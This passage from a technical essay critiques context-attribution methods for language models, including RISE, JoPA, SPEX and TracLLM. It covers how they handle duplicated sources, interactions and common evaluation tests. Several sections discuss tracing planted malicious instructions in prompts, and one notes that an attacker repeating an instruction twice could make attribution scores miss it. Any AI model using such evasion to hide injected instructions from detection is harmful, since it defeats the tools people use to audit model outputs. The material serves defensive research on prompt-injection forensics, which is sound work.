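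where the average runs over many prompts and outputs. If we already know the rest of the prompt, this measures how much better we can predict the output after reading source i. It is never negative, and it is 0 if source i makes no difference to the prediction. RISE divides each source's value by the sum of all the values, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so positive scores add up to almost exactly 1.

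Sengupta and colleagues claim that, with their scoring method, repeating a source shouldn't raise its importance and adding redundant text shouldn't disturb the scores of other sources. They expect this to make explanations more stable when somebody paraphrases or reorders a prompt, and to avoid giving undue weight to repeated malicious instructions. They also suggest using the scores to select a shorter context, and computing them from stored results instead of running the model again for each source.

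The definition has an advantage for correlated sources. In the French example, the remark about Lyon gives no further information once we know whether the instruction is present, so it scores 0. The instruction still gives 0.47 bits once we know whether the remark is present, because the two don't always occur together. RISE therefore gives all the credit to the instruction, while the conditional Shapley value gives 40% to the remark. But this result depends on the 10% of prompts where only one of the two sentences appears. If they always occurred together, both would score 0.

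Sengupta and colleagues prove (Corollary 1) that two exact duplicates both get a RISE score of 0 because each has a conditional mutual information of 0. Once we have read either copy, the other adds nothing.

Sengupta and colleagues' explanations of RISE don't match its definition. In one example, person A tells a walker to turn left, B repeats the advice, and C disagrees. The walker turns left, and Sengupta and colleagues say that a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing. But if B always repeats A, the definition gives A nothing either, and it has no rule for favoring the first speaker. Sengupta and colleagues also say that when two passages contain the same information, RISE gives credit to "at most one of them", which is true only because it credits neither.

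The same problem affects their example of a safety instruction that appears five times. They object that other methods may give the instruction about five times as much importance, and say that its importance should stay the same however often it appears. But leave-one-out would give each of the five copies a score of 0, and the Shapley value would keep their total the same. RISE gives the instruction a positive score when it appears once and a total of 0 when it appears five times. If an attacker pasted a malicious instruction into a prompt twice, both copies would score 0, and someone looking for high scores would miss them.

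If every source has a copy, all the conditional values are 0, and the scores no longer add up to 1. Researchers have to estimate these values from data. An estimate of 0.001 for one source and 0 for the rest would give that source nearly 100% of the credit, even if the 0.001 was only an estimation error. Sengupta and colleagues say they report cases where the sum of these values is close to zero.

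### A counterexample to the stability result

Their Proposition 1 is stronger than Corollary 1. They claim that if a new source gives no information about the output beyond what the context already provides, adding it leaves the RISE scores of all the original sources unchanged. They don't print a proof, and a single duplicate is enough to disprove it.

Suppose one source gives the library's opening hour, either ten or eleven, and another gives its closing hour, either four or five. Across many prompts, all four combinations are equally common, and the model repeats both hours. Each source then provides one bit of information that the other doesn't, so each has a RISE score of ½.

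Now we add an exact copy of the source that gives the opening hour. The copy meets the condition in Proposition 1, because anyone who has read the original sources can predict the output perfectly without it.

| Source | Information before | RISE before | Information after | RISE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hour | 1 bit | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of opening hour | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Closing hour | 1 bit | ½ | 1 bit | 1 |

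According to Proposition 1, both original scores should have stayed at ½. Instead, the opening hour's score fell to 0 and the closing hour's score doubled to 1, although neither the source for the closing hour nor the output changed.

The three demands lead to the same conclusion. RISE treats identical sources equally, and its scores can't add up to more than 1. If a context has one informative source, that source scores 1. If Proposition 1 were true, the source would keep that score after we added a copy. The copy would also have to score 1, which would bring the total to 2, so Proposition 1 must be false.

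Proposition 1 holds for a passage that is unrelated to both the output and the other sources. Adding an unrelated weather report, for example, changes no prediction, so it changes no conditional information. It is a mistake to treat a copy the same way, because a copy adds no new information about the output but changes how much new information the original provides.

### From many prompts to one

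Conditional mutual information describes a collection of prompts. When we want to explain a single response, each source has one fixed text, and there is no variation to measure. The obvious replacement is the log ratio inside the average, calculated for the response that the model actually gave:

ln p(response | all sources) − ln p(response | all sources except i).

We can get the second probability by deleting source i and running the model again. This requires no assumption about the missing text, but it makes the score exactly the leave-one-out score on the log scale. RISE instead defines p(Y | rest) as an average over what the missing source might have contained given the others, as in a conditional value function.

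We could also average the log ratio over all the responses that the model might have given to the full prompt. This average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and measures how far the model's probabilities move when we remove the source. It is still a leave-one-out score, with a different measure of the output, so two perfect copies each score 0.

Near-duplicates then have the same problem as before, because RISE turns tiny scores into shares. In the earlier example, leave-one-out gave passages A and B shares of 67% and 33%. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if we treat all other responses as a single alternative, the scores are about 0.0031 and 0.0009, which gives a more lopsided split of 78% and 22%.

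### Tests on GPT-2

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with questions from the reading dataset SQuAD. They repeated, paraphrased or reordered parts of each prompt and scored only the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Their main comparison used 20 examples. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between scores before and after the edit. Dup-Split measures how much credit splits across duplicates, and lower is better.

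| Method | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation (removing sources) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| RISE in the appendix, duplication | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| RISE in the appendix, paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| RISE in the appendix, reordering | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

In the main comparison, RISE had the least stable ranking and the lowest top-5 overlap. Sengupta and colleagues write that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the other methods, but attention had a lower Dup-Split. RISE did better than perturbation only on Dup-Split.

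The appendix figures are much better than those in the main table, and they can't be a breakdown of the same results. The three appendix figures for rank stability average 0.72, compared with 0.31 in the main table, and those for Dup-Split average 0.08, compared with 0.50. According to the appendix, its figures cover all validation examples, so the samples may differ, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The claim about redundancy fits the appendix figures but contradicts the main table.

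Sengupta and colleagues reply that the lower rank stability is intentional, because RISE moves credit away from redundant copies towards sources that provide unique information. This is fair for duplication, since a method that gives copies a score of 0 has to change the ranking when somebody adds a copy. Rank correlation is also a poor measure when scores are nearly tied.

But the reply is hard to reconcile with their other claims. According to the abstract, RISE produces significantly more stable explanations than perturbation methods, and according to Proposition 1, redundant text doesn't change the original scores. They also state in advance that any change in the scores counts as instability of the explanation when the output stays the same. By that standard, a correlation of 0.31 is a failure. If it is a success, rank stability can't be evidence in favour of the method, and we need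 another test to distinguish useful changes from noise.

Another test used 30 examples with overlapping passages. It measured how much more the answer's probability fell after removing the two highest-scoring sources than after removing the two lowest-scoring ones. It also measured how much the methods split credit between overlapping passages, where a lower score was better.

| Method | Gap between top and bottom sources | Split between overlapping passages |
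|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.8445 ± 0.0914 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |

The results for RISE and leave-one-out match in every digit, including the spread. We would expect this if the researchers used the single-prompt version of RISE, which is a leave-one-out score. Removing one source at a time corrects the failures of attention as well as RISE does, although the researchers present the results as RISE correcting them.

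However, RISE can't have been the same as leave-one-out throughout the paper. In the earlier example, a removal method gave the question 92% of the credit, but RISE-Lite, the lightweight version of RISE, gave it almost none. RISE-Lite divided the credit among the system instruction and three passages, one of which received 39%. Sengupta and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the question no longer dominates the scores.

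Yet if the score is defined as conditional mutual information, the question should score high unless the passages or the instruction reveal it. The same passages can answer many questions, so knowing which one the user asked usually tells us a lot about the output. A score near 0 must therefore come from how RISE-Lite estimates the information, or from a collection of prompts in which the question hardly varies once the passages are known.

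## What can be reported besides one score per source?

Equal treatment, adding up and copy invariance conflict because giving each source one score means dividing a single effect among sources that could each have produced it. We can avoid dividing the effect by scoring copies as a group, listing the sets of sources that matter, or measuring how much each pair overlaps. We can also give every copy full credit and accept that the scores add up to more than the effect.

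### Scoring near-duplicates as a group

To group near-duplicates, we compute the similarity of every two sources, put pairs whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold in the same group, and then keep or remove each group as a whole. In the duplicate example, the group scores 1 under every removal method, and adding another copy doesn't change that score. Comparing texts takes little computation, and scoring fewer units requires fewer ablations.

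We can still divide the credit afterwards. The Owen value, which Lu and colleagues tested on teams of agents, divides credit among groups first and then within each group. In the earlier example of a press release on four websites and one independent newspaper report, the Shapley value gives the four copies of the press release 80% of the credit in total. If the copies form one group and the newspaper report forms another, the Owen value gives each group ½ of the credit, so each copy gets ⅛.

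These results depend on the threshold. A lower one might group the newspaper with the press release, which would cut the newspaper's share from 50% to 20%. A threshold that is too high separates paraphrases and brings the original problem back. If the threshold is 0.85 and a small edit lowers the similarity of two paraphrases from 0.86 to 0.84, one group with a leave-one-out score of 1 becomes two sources that each score 0.

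Sometimes no similarity threshold groups sources correctly, because similar texts can't always replace each other. "Opens at ten" and "opens at eleven" differ by one word but contradict each other, while "opens at ten" and "the doors open at 10 a.m." share less wording but mean the same thing. Similarity can also link sources in a chain. A sentence that gives a library's opening and closing hours resembles one that gives only the opening hour and another that gives only the closing hour. All three may end up in one group, even though the last two have no information in common.

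Partial overlap is hard to express with groups. If A gives the opening and closing hours and B gives only the opening hour, the group's score of 1 doesn't show that B contains only half of the information in A, so we should also report the value of each member alone.

We can check a proposed group by removing each member on its own and then removing the whole group. If the members can replace one another, removing one has a small effect, but removing all of them has a large one. For a group of three, this takes four runs in addition to the full-context run.

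### Searching for sources to remove together

Grouping by similarity requires us to guess which sources can replace one another. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the k tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the response the most. Its example is a prompt that asks for a story about a doctor and his patient. If we remove only "doctor" or only "patient", the model can infer the missing word from the other, so both words get low leave-one-out scores. According to the paper, "his" would get the highest score.

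Testing every set of three tokens in a 100-token prompt would take 161,700 runs. JoPA uses a random search instead:

1. Compute one gradient to estimate how strongly the response depends on each token, and mask the k tokens with the largest gradients.
2. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swap them.
3. Keep the swap if it lowers the probability of the response, and undo it otherwise.
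4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

*XPrompt* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. It masked three tokens and divided the response's new probability by its original one. For LLaMA-2 on news items, this ratio was 0.60 with tokens chosen by the joint search, 0.91 with leave-one-out and 0.94 with random tokens. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, the ratio was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower with the joint search than with leave-one-out.

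The search minimises the same probability that the ratio measures, so it has an advantage in this test. But the models' responses to the masked prompts also differed more from the originals in wording and meaning, which the search doesn't optimise directly.

The joint search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for leave-one-out. Chang and colleagues explain that the leave-one-out software generates the output again. With teacher forcing, leave-one-out needs only one run per token, so most of the time difference probably comes from the software.

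Exact copies can make this search fail. Suppose we apply it to 42 sentences, two of which are identical, with k = 2. Masking one copy doesn't lower the probability, so step 3 undoes the swap. The search can't reach the pair unless it starts with one of the copies already masked, and the gradients that choose the starting point can be 0 for both copies. Near-duplicates are easier to find, because masking the first usually lowers the probability slightly. The choice of k also matters, because with five copies and k = 3, at least two copies always remain unmasked.

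### Sufficient sets and removal sets

We can also look for sets of sources with a particular property, which doesn't require fixing k. A set is sufficient if the response remains likely when the model receives only that set, for example at least 95% as likely as with the full context. A set is a removal set if deleting it from the full context makes the response unlikely. Either kind of set is minimal if it loses its property when we take out any member.

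| Case | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are copies | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| A and B work only together | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| A is enough, and so are B and C together | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |

Leave-one-out finds only single-source removal sets, and scoring each source alone finds only single-source sufficient sets. The full lists of removal sets and sufficient sets distinguish all three cases.

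There may be several minimal sufficient sets, each of them a correct answer. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) gives an example from networks of arguments that support or attack one another. Changing either argument *a* or argument *e* is enough to reverse the ranking of two conclusions, so each forms a minimal sufficient set. Changing *d* and *e* together is also enough, but this set isn't minimal because changing *e* alone would do.

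One minimal sufficient set is easy to find if adding a source never makes the response less likely. We go through the sources one at a time and delete each unless deleting it would make the response unlikely, which takes 42 runs for 42 sentences. If two sentences are copies of each other, this procedure deletes the first and keeps the second. Going in reverse order keeps the first, so a report should say that it gives one of several possible sets. Listing all the minimal sufficient sets can be impractical. If any five of ten sources are enough, there are 252.

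The report should also state what happened to the other sources. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) argues that an explanation should mention which variables it assumes are safe from intervention. For example, a passage saying that the library opens at ten may be enough by itself for the answer "ten", but not if a later message in the context says that it now opens at eleven.

### Measuring how pairs overlap

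A set either meets the threshold or doesn't, while an interaction score measures how far two sources overlap:

interaction(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

On the idealised scale from 0 to 1, the interaction is −1 for duplicates, +1 for two passages that have an effect only together, and 0 for passages whose effects add up. In the partial-overlap example, it is 1 − 1 − ½ + 0 = −½.

The interaction between two sources can depend on the output scale. In the earlier example where one passage gave the opening hour and another the closing hour, the interaction is 0 on the log scale but 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = +0.64 on the probability scale.

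A context with 100 sources has 4,950 pairs. Measuring the interaction in every pair takes 5,051 runs, including one for each source alone and one with no sources. This is 50 times as many runs as leave-one-out takes.

The formula compares A and B with all other sources removed. If we keep the other sources and one of them is a third copy, the value is 1 whether we keep A, B, both or neither. The interaction is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which misses the overlap between A and B. If we instead average over random subsets of the other sources, keeping each with probability ½, the interaction between two of k copies is −1/2^(k−2). With five copies this is −0.125, so pair scores can shrink with repetition just as single-source scores do.

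Interactions among larger sets of sources are harder to interpret. The three-way interaction adds the value of all three sources together and the value of each source alone, then subtracts the values of the three pairs and of the empty context. For three copies of a passage, this gives 1 + 3 − 3 − 0 = +1. Three passages that work only together also have a three-way interaction of +1. To tell these cases apart, we need the pair interactions, which are −1 for the copies and 0 for the passages that work only together.

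### Estimating interactions with fewer runs

A context with 100 sources has about 79 million sets of one to five sources. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses the ablations with a code designed to correct errors in transmitted messages. Each important interaction then produces a distinctive pattern in the results, which a decoder uses to identify the sources involved.

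SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 sources. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a large set of sources interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too. Decision trees suit this structure, so they fit a collection of trees to random ablations and calculate the interactions from the trees. If we only want each pair's interaction with all other sources removed, testing every pair takes fewer runs than SPEX but more than ProxySPEX.

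Including interactions between sources improved predictions of what the model would do under random ablations. Across four datasets, including sentences from HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear LASSO formula. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. In one HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction linked exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

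Kang and colleagues also tested an image of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative ones. They interpret the negative interactions as redundancy. Neither study measured how well the estimates work as the number of copies of a passage grows.

Copies break SPEX's assumption that few interactions matter. With k copies, each of the 2^k − 1 nonempty sets of copies has a coefficient of size 1/2^k in the expansion that SPEX estimates. Ten copies therefore produce 1,023 coefficients of about 0.001 each. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

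Decision trees should handle copies better. A tree can check whether the first copy is present, then the second, and so on, so it needs only k splits for k copies. But the training data must include ablations where every copy is missing. Butler and colleagues used at most 8n log₂ n ablations for n sources, or about 5,300 for 100 sources. If ten of those sources were copies, only five ablations on average would drop all ten.

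Once we have estimated the interactions, we can use them to choose several sources to remove together, and we don't need to run the model again to make that choice. Butler and colleagues found that removing the sets they chose this way changed the output more than removing the sources with the largest LASSO weights. Both papers acknowledge that a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of scores.

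### Averaging only the largest contributions

*TracLLM* keeps one score per source but changes how it averages. In its example, a user asks when the second season of the television series Andor comes out, and the context contains both an ordinary announcement of the date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either text leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives both a low score.

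An estimate of the Shapley value averages a source's contribution over many random orders of the sources. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of these contributions, on the grounds that many orders provide little information. Suppose the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" depends on two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The second text adds a lot if the first is already present and little if it isn't, so the ordinary average dilutes its score.

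The same change raises the scores of copies. A copy adds 1 when it comes before the other copies and 0 otherwise. With up to five copies, each comes first in at least 20% of orders, so it scores 1. With ten copies, each comes first in 10% of orders and scores ½. As the number of copies rises from one to five, each still scores 1, so their total rises from 1 to 5.

Because the rule discards the smaller contributions, it gives two sources that work only together the same scores as two duplicates. Each source adds 1 in half of the orders, so each scores 1. The rule can also give an irrelevant source a positive score. If the source's contributions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest fifth of them average about 0.07. Even a source that lowers v on average can score well. If it raises v by 0.3 in 20% of orders and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, it scores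 +0.3, although its average effect is −0.18.

### How TracLLM searches a long context

TracLLM combines this rule with a group search that looks for the K most responsible texts. For a context of 200 texts and K = 5, it proceeds as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25 texts.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source.
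3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and split each in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each remaining group is a single text.

With 20 random orders per round, the search takes at most about 1,160 runs, while estimating Shapley values for all 200 texts takes 4,000. The groups are neighbouring texts, so the method needs no similarity threshold. The full system does this search with three scoring methods: each group alone, leave-one-out and the modified Shapley value. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each text the highest of its three scores. A text that is enough by itself can therefore score high however many copies it has.

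The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same kinds of planted text as the AttnTrace experiment with five copies. For Natural Questions, the planted texts were five different passages supporting one wrong answer, and for the long documents in MuSiQue, they were one instruction repeated five times. The table shows the fraction of each method's top five texts that were planted and the method's average time per response.

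| Method | Natural Questions | Time | MuSiQue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.11 | 2 s | 0.06 | 9 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 33 s | 0.17 | 192 s |
| Shapley, 10 orders for Natural Questions and 5 for MuSiQue | 0.82 | 152 s | 0.68 | 456 s |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.89 | 304 s | 0.95 | 1,876 s |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.83 | 180 s | 0.72 | 411 s |
| Each text alone | 0.87 | 2 s | 0.94 | 4 s |
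| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144 s | 0.94 | 404 s |

On Natural Questions, TracLLM also found 89% of the planted texts. Ordinary Shapley values computed with 20 orderings did equally well but took about twice as long, and more than four times as long on MuSiQue.

The duplicate example may explain why five orders weren't enough. The chance that a given copy never comes first in five random orders is 0.8⁵ = 33%, and such a copy would get an estimated score of 0. We would therefore expect to find about 67% of the copies, close to the 68% precision measured on MuSiQue. With 20 orders, the chance of missing a copy falls to about 1%.

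On Natural Questions, much of TracLLM's advantage seems to come from averaging only the largest contributions instead of all of them. When the group search used only the Shapley value, this change raised precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. On MuSiQue, with three planted instructions, it helped only slightly.

Scoring each text alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because any planted text was enough by itself. In two other experiments, which used GPT-4o-mini, the researchers planted two texts that worked only together. Scoring each text alone found 14% of the planted texts in one experiment and 36% in the other, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

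The paper also proves that the search finds every responsible text when any one of them is enough for the response, as in the duplicate example, or when the response needs all of them. The proof assumes that K is at least the number of responsible texts, that the Shapley values are exact, and that the value function is always 0 or 1.

The guarantee doesn't cover mixed cases. Suppose A alone is enough, and so are B and C together. If A and C fall in the same group, that group is enough without B, so B's group gets a score of 0. The search may then drop B along with the irrelevant texts. Copies can also fill all the available places. With K = 5 and six passages that all give the opening hour, the only passage with the closing hour might not make the list.

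When more than K texts in the context are responsible for the output, the TracLLM paper suggests removing the top K and running TracLLM again until the output changes. With ten planted instructions on MuSiQue, this took 2.11 rounds on average and found 80% of the planted passages. The repeated runs can find copies in a large group that a single top-five list would miss.

### Why common tests reward the wrong ranking

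Researchers often evaluate attribution scores by removing the k highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the log-probability of the response falls. When sources repeat each other, the result depends on k. In the earlier example, removing a detail lowered the log-probability by 0.5, and removing both copies of the main fact lowered it by 6. In the table, the copies are perfect substitutes, and an additional case has five copies instead of two. The Shapley value ranks the copies first, while leave-one-out ranks the detail first.

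| Copies | Sources removed | Fall with copies ranked first | Fall with detail ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |

When k is 1, the Shapley ranking looks useless because another copy remains, while leave-one-out is optimal by construction. With five copies, leave-one-out still looks better when k is 3. Random removal would also rank the detail first here, because each copy has a weight of only 6/16 = 0.375.

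Reporting several values of k helps only if the largest is at least the number of copies. In one TracLLM test on Natural Questions, the researchers planted three texts per question and removed the five texts that TracLLM ranked highest, so k exceeded the number of planted texts. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer 50% of the time before the removal and 7% after it, compared with 5% when nothing was planted.

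Another common test is the linear datamodeling score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this rank correlation to check how well summed scores predict the effects of random ablations.

In the duplicate example with five copies and a keep rate of ½, equal scores for all the copies have a rank correlation of only 0.31. Scores in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16 have a correlation of 0.30, so the test barely penalises an arbitrary division of credit. Giving all the credit to one copy lowers the correlation to 0.18. If none of the ablations drops every copy, v never changes and the correlation is undefined.

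Rank correlation gives tiny differences in probability as much weight as the loss of the whole fact. In a real model, each extra copy might raise the probability slightly, for example from 0.97 to 0.971. Equal scores would then predict the ranking of the ablations perfectly, and the correlation would rise from 0.31 to 1. If irrelevant sources caused changes of a similar size, the correlation would depend mostly on those changes.

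If a method finds one of the unmarked copies that Yuan and colleagues identified, a test against human-marked evidence wrongly counts that as an error.

### A small report in full

To see what a fuller report looks like, suppose a user asks for Tollan library's Saturday hours and the model answers, "Ten to four." The context has four passages:

- A: Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays.
- B: On Saturdays the doors of Tollan library open at 10 a.m.
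- C: Tollan library closes at four on Saturdays.
- D: Tollan library has a café.

We score the same response with the four passages in two orders, A–D–C–B and B–D–C–A, and delete passages without leaving a placeholder. The log-probability of the response is −6.00 with no passages, −0.10 with all four in the first order and −0.11 with all four in the second. All of these numbers are invented. The table gives how much the log-probability rises when a passage is the only one present and how much it falls when we remove that passage from the full context.

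| Source | Rise when alone | Fall when removed, A–D–C–B | Fall when removed, B–D–C–A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.80 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| B | 2.70 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| C | 2.95 | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A and B as a group | not measured | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| All four | – | 5.90 | 5.89 |

Sources A and B each raise the log-probability a lot when alone, but removing one has little effect while the other remains. They can therefore replace each other almost completely. Swapping them reverses which one scores higher under leave-one-out, so we shouldn't report either as more important. The swap hardly changes how much the log-probability falls when we remove both, so the model's dependence on the opening hour is stable.

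C has about the same effect whether we add it alone or remove it from the full context, so no other passage can replace it. The café passage makes almost no difference. In the first order, the leave-one-out scores of the four passages add up to only 3.11, while the scores of the group and C add up to 6.00, close to the total effect of 5.90. The low log-probability with no passages also rules out the model's prior knowledge of the hours as the reason A and B scored low.

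This report takes 16 runs. Swapping A and B adds only five, because a single passage has no order and removing both A and B leaves the same text either way. In general, testing two orders of n sources with g groups takes at most 3n + 2g + 3 runs. Each group is removed once per order because the remaining passages may also be in a different order. For 42 sentences and five groups, that is 139 runs, compared with 43 for leave-one-out.
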